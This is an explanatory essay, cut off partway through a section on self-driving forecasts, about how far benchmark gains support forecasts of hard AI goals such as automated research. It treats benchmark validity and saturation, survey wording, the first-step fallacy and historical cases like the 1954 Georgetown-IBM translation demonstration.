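# Inferring how near a hard AI goal is from progress on measurable sub-tasks

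## What is being inferred, and from what

Nobody can directly measure how far off some of the most discussed goals in artificial intelligence (AI) are, such as a machine that can do every human job or an AI system that conducts AI research by itself. Researchers can, however, test successive systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Forecasters, companies and governments use rising benchmark scores to estimate how far off these goals are. They may underestimate the distance because scores can improve steadily while a large amount of work remains unsolved, or overestimate it by assuming that much work remains when little does.

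A current example is the inference that automated AI research is near because coding agents now finish tasks that take people hours. Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes in March 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks two years later. If the trend holds, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. Anthropic is more guarded about the inference, conceding that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing which goals to pursue. It also concedes that the upward trends it reports may flatten, though it thinks this is unlikely.

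The inference rests on four premises:

1. The validity premise: the score tracks a real ability, here the ability to do software work.
2. The trend premise: the score will go on rising as it has risen.
3. The threshold premise: some known value of the score corresponds to the goal, for instance tasks a month long.
4. The sufficiency premise: the goal requires nothing that the score leaves out.

People who agree on the trend can still disagree about the conclusion. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses Anthropic's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people across most kinds of work. The analyst expects that by early 2027 AI systems will succeed more often than not at tasks that take a company's own research engineers a full day, but also expects events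 to have "clearly falsified" Anthropic's forecast by mid-2027.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, describes a similar division among experts. Some disagree about whether the current trajectory will continue, others about whether it leads to the right destination. The second question combines the threshold and sufficiency premises, which are worth separating because they fail differently. A forecaster who sets the threshold too low can correct the date by moving further along the same curve. If the goal also needs an ability that the score leaves out, no point on the curve gives the date.

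### The basic terms

Suppose a swimmer is training to cross the English Channel, about 33 kilometres at its narrowest, and her coach wants to know how close she is to being ready.

| Term | Meaning | The swimmer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The hard overall goal whose distance someone is estimating, stated so that one could tell when it has arrived | She walks ashore in France, having swum the whole way |
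| Progress measure | The score, index or rating whose movement the forecaster takes as a sign of progress | The longest distance she has swum in a heated pool |
| Threshold | The value of the progress measure at which the forecaster supposes that the target arrives | 33 kilometres in the pool |
| Saturation | The point at which the best performers score so near a test's maximum that it no longer tells them apart | Everyone in her squad holds the 50-metre badge |
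| Construct validity | The degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for | Pool distance measures endurance, and also how hard she pushes off the wall at each turn |
| External validity | The degree to which a result on the test holds for real work | Endurance in a warm pool may not carry over to a cold sea with tides |

The coach also has to assume that the skills measured in the pool are enough for swimming the Channel, which is the sufficiency premise. A Channel swimmer has to eat while afloat and put up with jellyfish, and swimming lengths in a pool doesn't test either ability.

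In AI, construct validity has been studied the most. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The task can misrepresent the phenomenon in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam. AIME's examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy because the exam forbids calculators, so a high score on these benchmarks would not predict performance with larger numbers.

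Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The sample stops at 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) raised the same worry about general-purpose benchmarks.

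In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If reasoning tests measure reasoning and knowledge tests measure knowledge, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. BBQ-accuracy, for example, is supposed to measure social bias, but its ranking of the models was more like those from the reasoning tests than those from the other bias tests.

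This result has a milder interpretation. The open models in the sample range so widely in size, from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that the larger ones may score higher on every capability test, whatever it measures. Even then, a rising "reasoning" score would be good evidence that models have improved in general but poor evidence about reasoning in particular. This matters to a forecaster whose target depends on one specific ability, such as judging which experiment to run next.

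*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) defines external validity as how well measurements generalise to real-world performance, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) frames it as the question of to whom, and where, the findings generalise. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional assignments, shows why this matters. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, pointed out on an Epoch podcast how self-contained the assignments are. The system receives the documents and instructions and hands back a file. A high score is good evidence that AI can do assignments of that sort, but in Burnham's view it would have been foolish to expect the automation of whole jobs to follow from it.

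Saturation bears on the trend premise, because a score cannot go on rising once it nears the top of its scale. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn the notion into a formula. They take the best score on a benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and ask whether the gap between them exceeds what chance would produce on n questions:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

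R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions on which the best system scores 92% and the fifth best 88%. The standard error SE is about 7.5 percentage points and R is 0.53. This gives an index of 0.75, which is in the paper's "high saturation" band. By this method, nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show saturation. That count depends on a choice in the formula, which divides by √n instead of the usual n to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. With n, the index in the example drops almost to zero and the benchmark counts as barely saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to n, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same band.

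They also distinguish saturation from stagnation and from human-level performance. A benchmark has stagnated when the leading systems cluster at a low score, and a new kind of model may spread them out again. Human-level performance differs from saturation because systems that all beat people may still differ from one another.

Once a benchmark saturates, developers tend to drop it. Several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 omit it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The paper also warns that developers may leave out a score because of cost or positioning. Whatever the reason, forecasters can no longer extend the old curve and have to start another on a harder test with a different scale.

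### The choice of target

The wording of the target can change forecasts by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The survey team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

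| Target | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The two 50% dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues rightly call this gap surprising. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. A gap of more than 60 years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

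It is unclear why respondents answered the questions about tasks and occupations differently. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations first had to give dates for four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not. Some respondents may also have taken full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption".

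That last misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues, who give both dates, say full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording excludes deployment.

Researchers' answers depended on how the question was asked, even when the target was the same. Those asked for the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away on average. Those asked for probabilities at fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away.

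Published forecasts differ partly because they date different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from the date people use it widely and the date it changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 may both be right.

The inference also relies more on the sufficiency premise for some targets than for others. AI research is mostly done at a computer, so a coding benchmark covers a fair part of it. Full automation of labour includes wiring houses and performing surgery, and a coding benchmark offers almost no evidence about either. A trend on that benchmark can therefore support a cautious forecast about automated research while being nearly worthless for forecasting the automation of all work.

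### A score that rises from 20 to 60

Suppose the best AI system scores 20 out of 100 on a set of programming tasks, and two years later the best system scores 60. A straight line through the two results climbs 20 points a year and reaches 100 four years after the first test.

An S-curve through the same two results gives a different answer. In the simplest kind, the odds of success (the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed) multiply by a constant factor in each period. A score of 20 means odds of 0.25 and a score of 60 means odds of 1.5, so the odds have grown sixfold in two years. At that rate, they reach 9 after two more years, a score of 90, and 54 two years later, a score of 98. The curve approaches 100 but never reaches it. If a quarter of the tasks contain errors that make a correct solution fail, the ceiling is 75, and an S-curve with that ceiling fits the two results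 equally well.

| Years since the first test | Straight line | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 41 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 79 | 70 |
| 4 | 100 | 90 | 73 |
| 6 | off the scale | 98 | 75 |

An extra test after one year would hardly have helped, because the three curves are within three points of one another at that time. They separate only after the forecast has been recorded.

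None of these dates is a date for the target until someone decides which score corresponds to the target. Suppose the target is an AI system that carries a research project from question to finished paper without human help. If a score of 70 is enough, two of the curves reach it about two and a half years after the first test and the other reaches it after about three years, and a forecaster who uses 100 as the threshold will overestimate how far off the target is. If each programming task takes a person an hour and a research project takes months, even a perfect score may not be enough, in which case the threshold is above the top of the scale.

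The project may also require abilities that the benchmark doesn't test, such as choosing a question worth asking. In that case, AI systems reach the target only when they have both abilities, so the date extrapolated from the benchmark is the earliest possible date, however well the curve fits. It is the actual date only if AI systems can also choose good questions by then.

Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, described making a mistake of this kind. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems that are hard to solve by searching the web, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than had occurred by the time systems scored 50%. His colleague Burnham replied that people expect more from benchmarks than they ever should have, and that current investment in AI suggests the scores did signal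 something large. Both accept the scores but disagree about how much else people could justifiably infer from them.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Evidence on the validity premise comes from studies of the benchmarks themselves and from experiments that compare success on a benchmark with success at real work. The main evidence on the trend premise is how scores have changed over time, together with backtests, in which a forecaster gives a method only the data available at some earlier date and scores its predictions against what followed.

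Past forecasts and historical cases are the best check on the threshold premise, because someone named a feat or a score in advance and later events showed whether reaching it also meant reaching the goal. Gap models are meant to supply what the threshold and sufficiency premises lack. They start from the point when a benchmark is saturated and add estimated time for each capability still missing.

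The material on the sufficiency premise is the most varied. Philosophers have argued over the first-step fallacy, the habit of taking early success as proof that the remaining steps are of the same kind. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of weak links, sub-tasks whose poor performance limits performance on the whole task. Records from firms and laboratories add a direct check, because when AI systems lack an ability, the records show people still doing the work that requires it.

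Expert surveys are awkward to use because each answer depends on all four premises at once. A researcher who answers "2047" may doubt the trend, the threshold or neither, and readers cannot tell which from the date alone.

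## Arguments over whether partial progress shows the goal is near

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist, organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952, when he was probably the only person in the world working mainly on the subject. Within seven years, more than 200 people were working on it, and many of them felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, called this an illusion. Researchers had quickly solved many problems, and expert readers could often make sense of the machines' output, but the solved problems were the simplest ones and the "few" that remained were very hard.

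Counting problems as if they were all the same size can make a goal look nearer than it is. Suppose a team lists 100 problems and solves 90 of them in two years. By count, the work is 90% done, but if each of the last ten takes a year, the team is only two years into a twelve-year project. The count will overstate progress to some degree for any team that starts with the easiest problems.

Bar-Hillel later generalised the point as the "fallacy of the first step". Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts his view that it usually takes much less to get from failure to a bad performance than from a bad performance to a correct one. At a conference in 1967, he gave the example of a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well, which doesn't show that it can play the rest.

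The day before, Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had told the same audience that his colleague Richard Greenblatt's program already played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded in his talk that he seemed to have been wrong. He later went to MIT and played the program. It made standard opening moves, each within about a second. By the tenth move Bar-Hillel was bored, and he chose a move that experts would not have recommended. The program computed for a minute and a half and then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

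One game is weak evidence, but it shows how a progress measure can mislead. A program can copy good opening moves from books without being able to judge an unfamiliar position. Bar-Hillel's warning held as a forecast about chess for only thirty years, however, until a computer beat the world champion.

### From a long road to no road

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, made a more radical objection. The RAND Corporation hired him in the 1960s to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus accepted that they had shown computers solving certain types of problem, but found no evidence of insight into intelligence itself. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he described a recurring pattern of success with simple mechanical tasks, great expectations, and failure with more complicated behaviour. Simon had forecast that within twenty years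 machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Dreyfus attributed this and Simon's other forecasts to Bar-Hillel's fallacy. Even Marvin Minsky, an optimist at MIT, had conceded that methods that worked on easy problems "did not extend smoothly to the difficult ones".

Dreyfus returned to the subject in "A History of First Step Fallacies" (2012). He defined the fallacy, as quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), as supposing that all work on computer intelligence so far lies on "a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even a trivial advance counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing.

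Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus used the same phrase for different claims. Bar-Hillel thought that much more work remained than it seemed, which challenges the trend and threshold premises. Dreyfus denied that this kind of progress led to the goal at all, which challenges the sufficiency premise. A forecaster who accepts Bar-Hillel's point should predict a later date, while one who accepts Dreyfus's has no basis for inferring a date from this progress.

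Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, follows Dreyfus in rejecting the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She finds this belief in descriptions of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much larger. Like Dreyfus, she sees common sense as the unexpected obstacle. It includes basic knowledge of space, time, causality and other people, and the ability to use that knowledge in new situations. But she is less categorical than he was, and leaves open whether larger networks and more data could give current systems the understanding they lack.

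### What the argument proves

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. AI systems have begun to do part of what the target requires.
2. Researchers tend to solve the easier parts first, and the remaining parts may need different methods.
3. Early success would therefore occur whether the remaining work was short or long.
4. So early success by itself does not show that the target is near.

This is a good argument for a modest conclusion, but it doesn't show that the target is far off. Inferring that the rest must be hard because the first step was easy is the same error in reverse. Bar-Hillel came close to making this error in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), which called complete automation of translation "wholly utopian". Yet Mitchell (2021) listed translating sentences between hundreds of languages among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines.

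Nor does the argument show that early success is worthless as evidence. Step 3 is a matter of degree, because a success may be likelier if the target is near than if it is far. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × P(success if near) / P(success if far)

Suppose a forecaster gives the target a 20% chance of being near, or odds of 1 to 4. An AI system then passes an exam that it had a 90% chance of passing if the target was near and a 60% chance if the target was far. The odds rise by a factor of 1.5, so the chance rises from 20% to 27%, a much smaller increase than the headline about the exam suggests.

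Analogies with the Moon don't settle whether progress in AI shows that human-level AI is near. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks offers a more careful analogy than the monkey climbing a tree to reach the Moon. He compares current AI to aircraft, which transformed the world and kept improving but could never have reached the Moon, because that took rockets. He adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is, meaning how hard human-level intelligence will be to achieve. That uncertainty is a reason to distrust forecasts that it will arrive soon, but it is equally a reason to doubt his own confidence that human-level AI will be out of reach "for a long, long time".

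A reader replied to Brooks that there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, but there are useful machines between today's AI and human-level AI. The reader preferred a comparison with the synthesis of organic molecules, which people once thought required a vital force but chemists achieved gradually. Both analogies are coherent, and choosing between them requires already having a view on whether the remaining work is continuous with the work done so far.

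### Problems that reveal their parts gradually

Steve Newman's blog post *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) gives a different reason for expecting forecasts to slip. He argues that some problems have later parts that people can see only after solving the earlier ones. Cancer researchers, for example, first needed drugs that attack cancer cells. Once they had some, they found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, and realised that cancer is many diseases. They then had to get drugs deep into solid tumours and keep mutations from making tumours resistant. Similarly, a driverless car must be able to keep to its lane before it can get far enough to encounter a fire crew.

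A small calculation shows what this does to a forecast. Suppose a project has ten known problems, the team solves one a month, and every two solutions reveal one new problem. After ten months, when the team had expected to finish, five problems remain. The team now expects to need five more months but will need ten. In general, if a project starts with n known problems and each solution reveals k new ones on average, the true total is

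n / (1 − k), for k below 1.

With ten known problems, the total is 20 if k is 0.5 and 100 if k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the list of remaining problems grows as the team works.

Newman's conclusion that estimates extrapolated from current abilities are "always likely to be optimistic" is too strong. In the example, a forecaster who has recorded how fast new problems appear can double the estimate. Solving a problem can also shorten the list, by showing that one method handles several items or that an item was never necessary. Newman himself warns that AI may master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly because they turn out not to need general intelligence.

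### What chess turned out to need

Newman writes that in the early days of computing, people assumed a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess, because the only known chess players were people, who can also do many other things. Programmers then wrote decent chess programs that searched through possible moves and had very little to do with general intelligence.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Many considered it a triumph for AI, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. American Heritage reported that most people later saw the win merely as proof that chess could be reduced to something simpler.

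Observers at first reasoned that chess takes thinking, so a machine that plays it well must think. They later concluded that Deep Blue played well without thinking, so chess must not require it. Deep Blue's result fits both arguments, but its inability to do anything else supports the second, since that would be strange if it had acquired a general ability.

Newman makes a similar argument about a later result. He says that a few years before GPT-4, almost anyone would have expected a top mark in Advanced Placement biology, an exam for American school pupils, to require substantial reasoning. GPT-4's performance suggested to him that shallow reasoning and an enormous base of knowledge were enough. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from chess, because GPT-4 could also write essays, summarise documents and produce working code.

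Chess is usually cited as a warning against optimism, but it could also mislead people into being too pessimistic. Anyone who thought that good chess required general intelligence would have expected the two to arrive together, and so would have predicted machine chess decades later than it came. When a task turns out to require less than people thought, the expected date for that task moves earlier, while the date for general intelligence stays the same. For a target such as automated AI research, much of the disagreement is over whether it, like chess, will turn out not to require general intelligence.

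### Moravec's paradox

People tend to judge how hard a task is by how hard they find it. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that this is a poor guide to what machines find hard. Computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. His explanation, which Mitchell quotes, is that sensory and motor skills rest on a billion years of evolution and work mostly without awareness, so people don't notice how much they involve. People do notice the steps of deliberate reasoning, which evolved recently and takes effort.

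Mitchell uses the paradox to argue against optimists. An AI system that passes a difficult exam may still lack abilities so ordinary that nobody thought to test them. Google DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging of domains, and Mitchell asks, "Challenging for whom?" The psychologist Gary Marcus had pointed out that charades, which is easy for people, was much harder than Go for AI.

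But the paradox also gives reasons to expect some goals sooner. If chess and Go were always easy for machines, mathematics and programming may also be easier for them than people assume. This matters most for goals that consist largely of desk work, such as automating AI research. The paradox suggests a later date for automating all labour, because much of it is physical.

Neither use is very secure. Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, and research has neither, so arguing from games to physics is another inference from partial progress. The evolutionary explanation also fits the evidence only loosely. Recognising faces and voices is an ancient ability that people use without effort, yet Mitchell counts image and speech recognition among the areas where deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, advanced most in the 2010s. The paradox is a good reason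 to distrust human difficulty as a measure of how hard a task is for machines, but it doesn't provide another measure.

### Gains on many tasks at once

Optimists argue that language models show a sign of general progress that chess programs lacked, because they have improved at translation, programming, law exams and biology together. A *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* makes this case against Mitchell. The reviewer argues that even narrow methods carry over somewhat, since DeepMind went quickly from AlphaGo, which plays Go, to MuZero, which can also play Atari video games, and that GPT-3 was already "kinda general". The reviewer guesses that chess amounts to 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 to 1%, which puts GPT-3 nearer to general intelligence than to chess in orders of magnitude. That conclusion depends on the logarithmic scale as much as on the guesses, because on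 an ordinary scale 99% remains. The reviewer also grants that the first-step fallacy is real and that researchers should expect diminishing returns.

Newman answers that many successes may be the same success repeated. For example, nobody asks whether a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments will soon outpace cyclists in the Tour de France.

In the earlier calculation, an AI system passes ten exams, and each pass multiplies the odds that the target is near by 1.5. If the exams test unrelated abilities, the odds rise by a factor of 58 and a 20% chance becomes 94%. If they all test the same ability, so that a system that passes one will pass the rest, the chance rises only to 27%. Desai and colleagues found correlations between benchmarks with different names, which suggests that ten exams provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would.

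In 2023, Newman said that the tasks language models had succeeded at needed no background information, and that a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes without going back to revise. Three years later, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take people about twelve hours, succeeding about half the time. Work that long can hardly consist of a few minutes' thought in a single pass, so the boundary Newman drew has not held, at least in software. His more general argument still stands, because it implies only that new obstacles will come into view.

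### Ingredients that nobody specifies

Sceptics often say that current systems lack some essential ingredient, and their opponents complain that they never say what it is. McCarthy (1986) objected that the Dreyfus brothers' account of common sense depended on an ability to recognise similarity that they left "undescribed". The objection is fair, because if nobody can say what would count as having the ingredient, no result can show that a machine has acquired it. The term "common sense" has the same weakness, and Mitchell admits that it has become an umbrella term for whatever today's systems lack.

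Dreyfus was more specific on other occasions. He claimed, for example, that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert (1968) ridiculed this claim in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replying that whether a given arm can intercept a ball is a routine technical question, and that the existential philosophers Dreyfus cited had nothing to say about it.

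*What Computers Can't Do* makes both testable and untestable claims. Dreyfus wrote that people can recognise patterns that are skewed, incomplete or obscured by noise, and that a machine would have to do the same to equal them, which can be tested. He also wrote that such a machine must use cues that remain "on the fringes of consciousness", but no test score could confirm or refute that claim. Sceptics who want forecasts to reflect their doubts should specify a task they think machines will fail.

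Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson for students on language models, do better in this respect. They predict that models will have trouble with rare situations missing from the training data, and that their output will degrade as they increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Being specific also exposed them to error. They mock the optimist who says that language models can't do mathematics yet but will only get better, and the models did get better at mathematics.

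Sceptics who don't specify the remaining obstacles may still have a point. If Newman is right that some parts of a problem are discovered late, nobody could name them now, and requiring a full specification would rule out a real possibility. An unnamed obstacle can justify a wider range of dates, but not a confident prediction that the target is far off.

### Moving the goalposts

AI researchers have long complained that critics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Newman defends the practice, arguing that people can see that a goal was incomplete only by reaching it. This is reasonable if the critic is changing the measure of progress. For example, someone who wants to know when machines will match people in general might stop using chess as a measure after learning how chess programs work. That person has kept the same target and found a better way to measure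 distance from it.

Reinterpreting a machine's success as not requiring the ability being tested is less reasonable when critics do it automatically. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (*American Scientist*, 2012) asks in its subtitle whether AI will create mindlike machines or show how much a mindless machine can do. A critic who gives the second answer whatever a machine does has ruled out any evidence for the first. To avoid this, a critic should either say in advance which result would change their mind or afterwards give independent evidence that the system succeeded without the ability, such as its failure on closely related tasks.

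Enthusiasts also make goals seem near, or already reached, by redefining them to be easier. Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if its written conversation could pass for a person's. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, describes AI researchers as alternately claiming Turing as their patron and disowning him, embarrassed that their programs could not pass his test. Mitchell mentions attempts to redefine "full self-driving" so that existing cars would qualify.

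### What would favour each side

Because both sides can explain past successes, the useful evidence is evidence on which their expectations differ.

| What to observe | Favours a nearer target | Favours a more distant one |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that nobody trained the system for | Scores rise along with those on familiar tasks | Scores rise only after developers train on similar tasks |
| A list of missing abilities, written in advance | The list gets shorter | Each solution adds new items |
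| The effort behind each equal gain | It stays level or falls | It climbs steeply |
| A limit that a sceptic has named | New systems pass it without special work | It persists while other scores improve |

Performance on tasks a system was not trained on bears most directly on Dreyfus's claim that no continuum exists, but it is difficult to measure. Language models train on so much text that outsiders can rarely rule out that it included something similar to the test, and developers can prepare for a test once it is public. Designers of new tests try to avoid these problems by inventing unfamiliar tasks, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, and keeping some of them secret.

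Even a clear success on such tasks would not refute Bar-Hillel's point. A system might attempt every new task but do most of them badly, or do nearly all of a job well but fail at the one part the rest depends on. How far it then is from correct performance depends on how quickly errors disappear, which a forecaster has to measure separately.

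## Machine translation, self-driving cars and radiology: cases of hidden remaining work

Experts once expected machines to take over translation, driving and the reading of medical scans within a few years, because machines had already done parts of each job well. All these forecasts failed, though for different reasons. We can compare them by what people measured, what they inferred from it, what was missing, and how long the missing part took to supply.

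### The Georgetown demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed English translations almost at once. IBM had built the system with Georgetown University. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reports that it contained only 250 word stems and endings and six rules. The rules matched code numbers that the linguists had attached to dictionary entries. The stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the program chose between them by checking the code on the ending. Another rule reversed the order of two words, so the Russian equivalent of "general major" became "major general".

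The team measured the demonstration's success on about sixty sentences it had chosen in advance. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who headed the project with an IBM director, inferred a great deal from it. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as 100 rules. A newspaper reported that 100 rules would cover a vocabulary of 20,000 words. That is eighty times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about seventeen times as many rules, so the estimate depended on most new words fitting patterns the team had already handled. Dostert also forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating important subjects in several languages.

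The chosen sentences avoided most of the difficulty of translation. None was a question, contained a negative or joined two clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The program used at most two English equivalents for each Russian word and checked only neighbouring items. Hutchins thinks that with a larger dictionary it could have translated more chemistry sentences built on the same patterns. But about twenty of the chosen sentences were on other topics, and these impressed the journalists most. The team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for them, so translating them successfully was no evidence that the program could translate others.

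Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, but its researchers abandoned the 1954 coding after studying it for a few months. Anyone who had extrapolated from a vocabulary of 250 words to one of 20,000 would have been relying on a method that its developers dropped.

Some people saw this at the time. Neil Macdonald, who wrote one of the more detailed reports in 1954, compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk and warned that a vast amount of work remained. Newspapers also reported how small the system was, so readers had the facts they needed to discount Dostert's forecast.

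### The box in the pen

Six years later, Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, pointed out that translation can require knowledge that a larger dictionary would not supply. In his example, a boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finds it, and the text then says "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A computer in 1960 had no information about the relative sizes of boxes and pens.

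Many researchers hoped that a program could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from the words around it. Bar-Hillel showed why this would sometimes fail. A program that takes "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means a writing pen will correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains the same words.

His colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, and that even that would not be enough, because people constantly infer new facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, without having memorised either fact. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a reader would. He conceded that sentences of this kind might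 be rare in scientific texts, but if any occurred, a human editor would have to check the output.

Bar-Hillel also showed how researchers could choose a progress measure that hid the remaining work. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings if many of its words have several meanings. Suppose a program settles all but four words and leaves three options for each, so that 81 renderings remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the possible renderings, but a fifth of the words are still undecided, and if it guesses them, it will get the whole sentence right once in 81 attempts on average.

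In the decade after the demonstration, results disappointed the American agencies funding the research. They set up a committee, ALPAC, which complained in its 1966 report that people had to edit machine translations extensively. It pointed out that the output of the 1954 system had needed no editing, while that of later Georgetown systems did. Hutchins considers this comparison a mistake, because the 1954 system was a showcase for selected sentences and the later ones were attempts at real translation. The demonstration had therefore made good translation look close in 1954 and genuine progress look like decline in 1966. American funding for the field fell sharply after the report.

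Dostert's five-year forecast period ended in 1959. Free online services offered rough translations from the late 1990s, but fluent general-purpense translation came only after Google and others adopted neural networks around 2016, almost sixty years late. A more modest forecast would have been more accurate. In 1960, Bar-Hillel thought that a machine and a human editor working together could produce commercial translations in the near future.

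When asked to translate the paragraph about John, current language models generally take "pen" to mean a playpen. This is weak evidence that they have the knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind, because his example has been in print for over sixty years and is almost certainly in their training data. Winograd schemas are a somewhat better test. They are questions about what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". By 2020, language models answered about nine in ten correctly, although researchers had found statistical clues to the answer in some of the questions.

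Bar-Hillel correctly identified the knowledge that translation programs lacked, but he misjudged how it could be supplied. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could resolve his example, and he also ruled out human-quality automatic translation even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962). Nobody ever wrote the encyclopedia. Neural networks instead learned much of the necessary knowledge from large amounts of text, a method that hardly anyone could have assessed in 1960.

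### From desert races to dated promises

In March 2004 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. None finished the course of about 140 miles, and the best covered just over seven. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The share of the desert course completed by the best vehicle had risen from 5% to 100% in a year and a half. DARPA made the task harder in 2007 by requiring vehicles to obey traffic rules among other moving cars on the streets of a disused air force base. Six teams finished.

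Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019 Tesla's head, Elon Musk, said that the company would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the following year.

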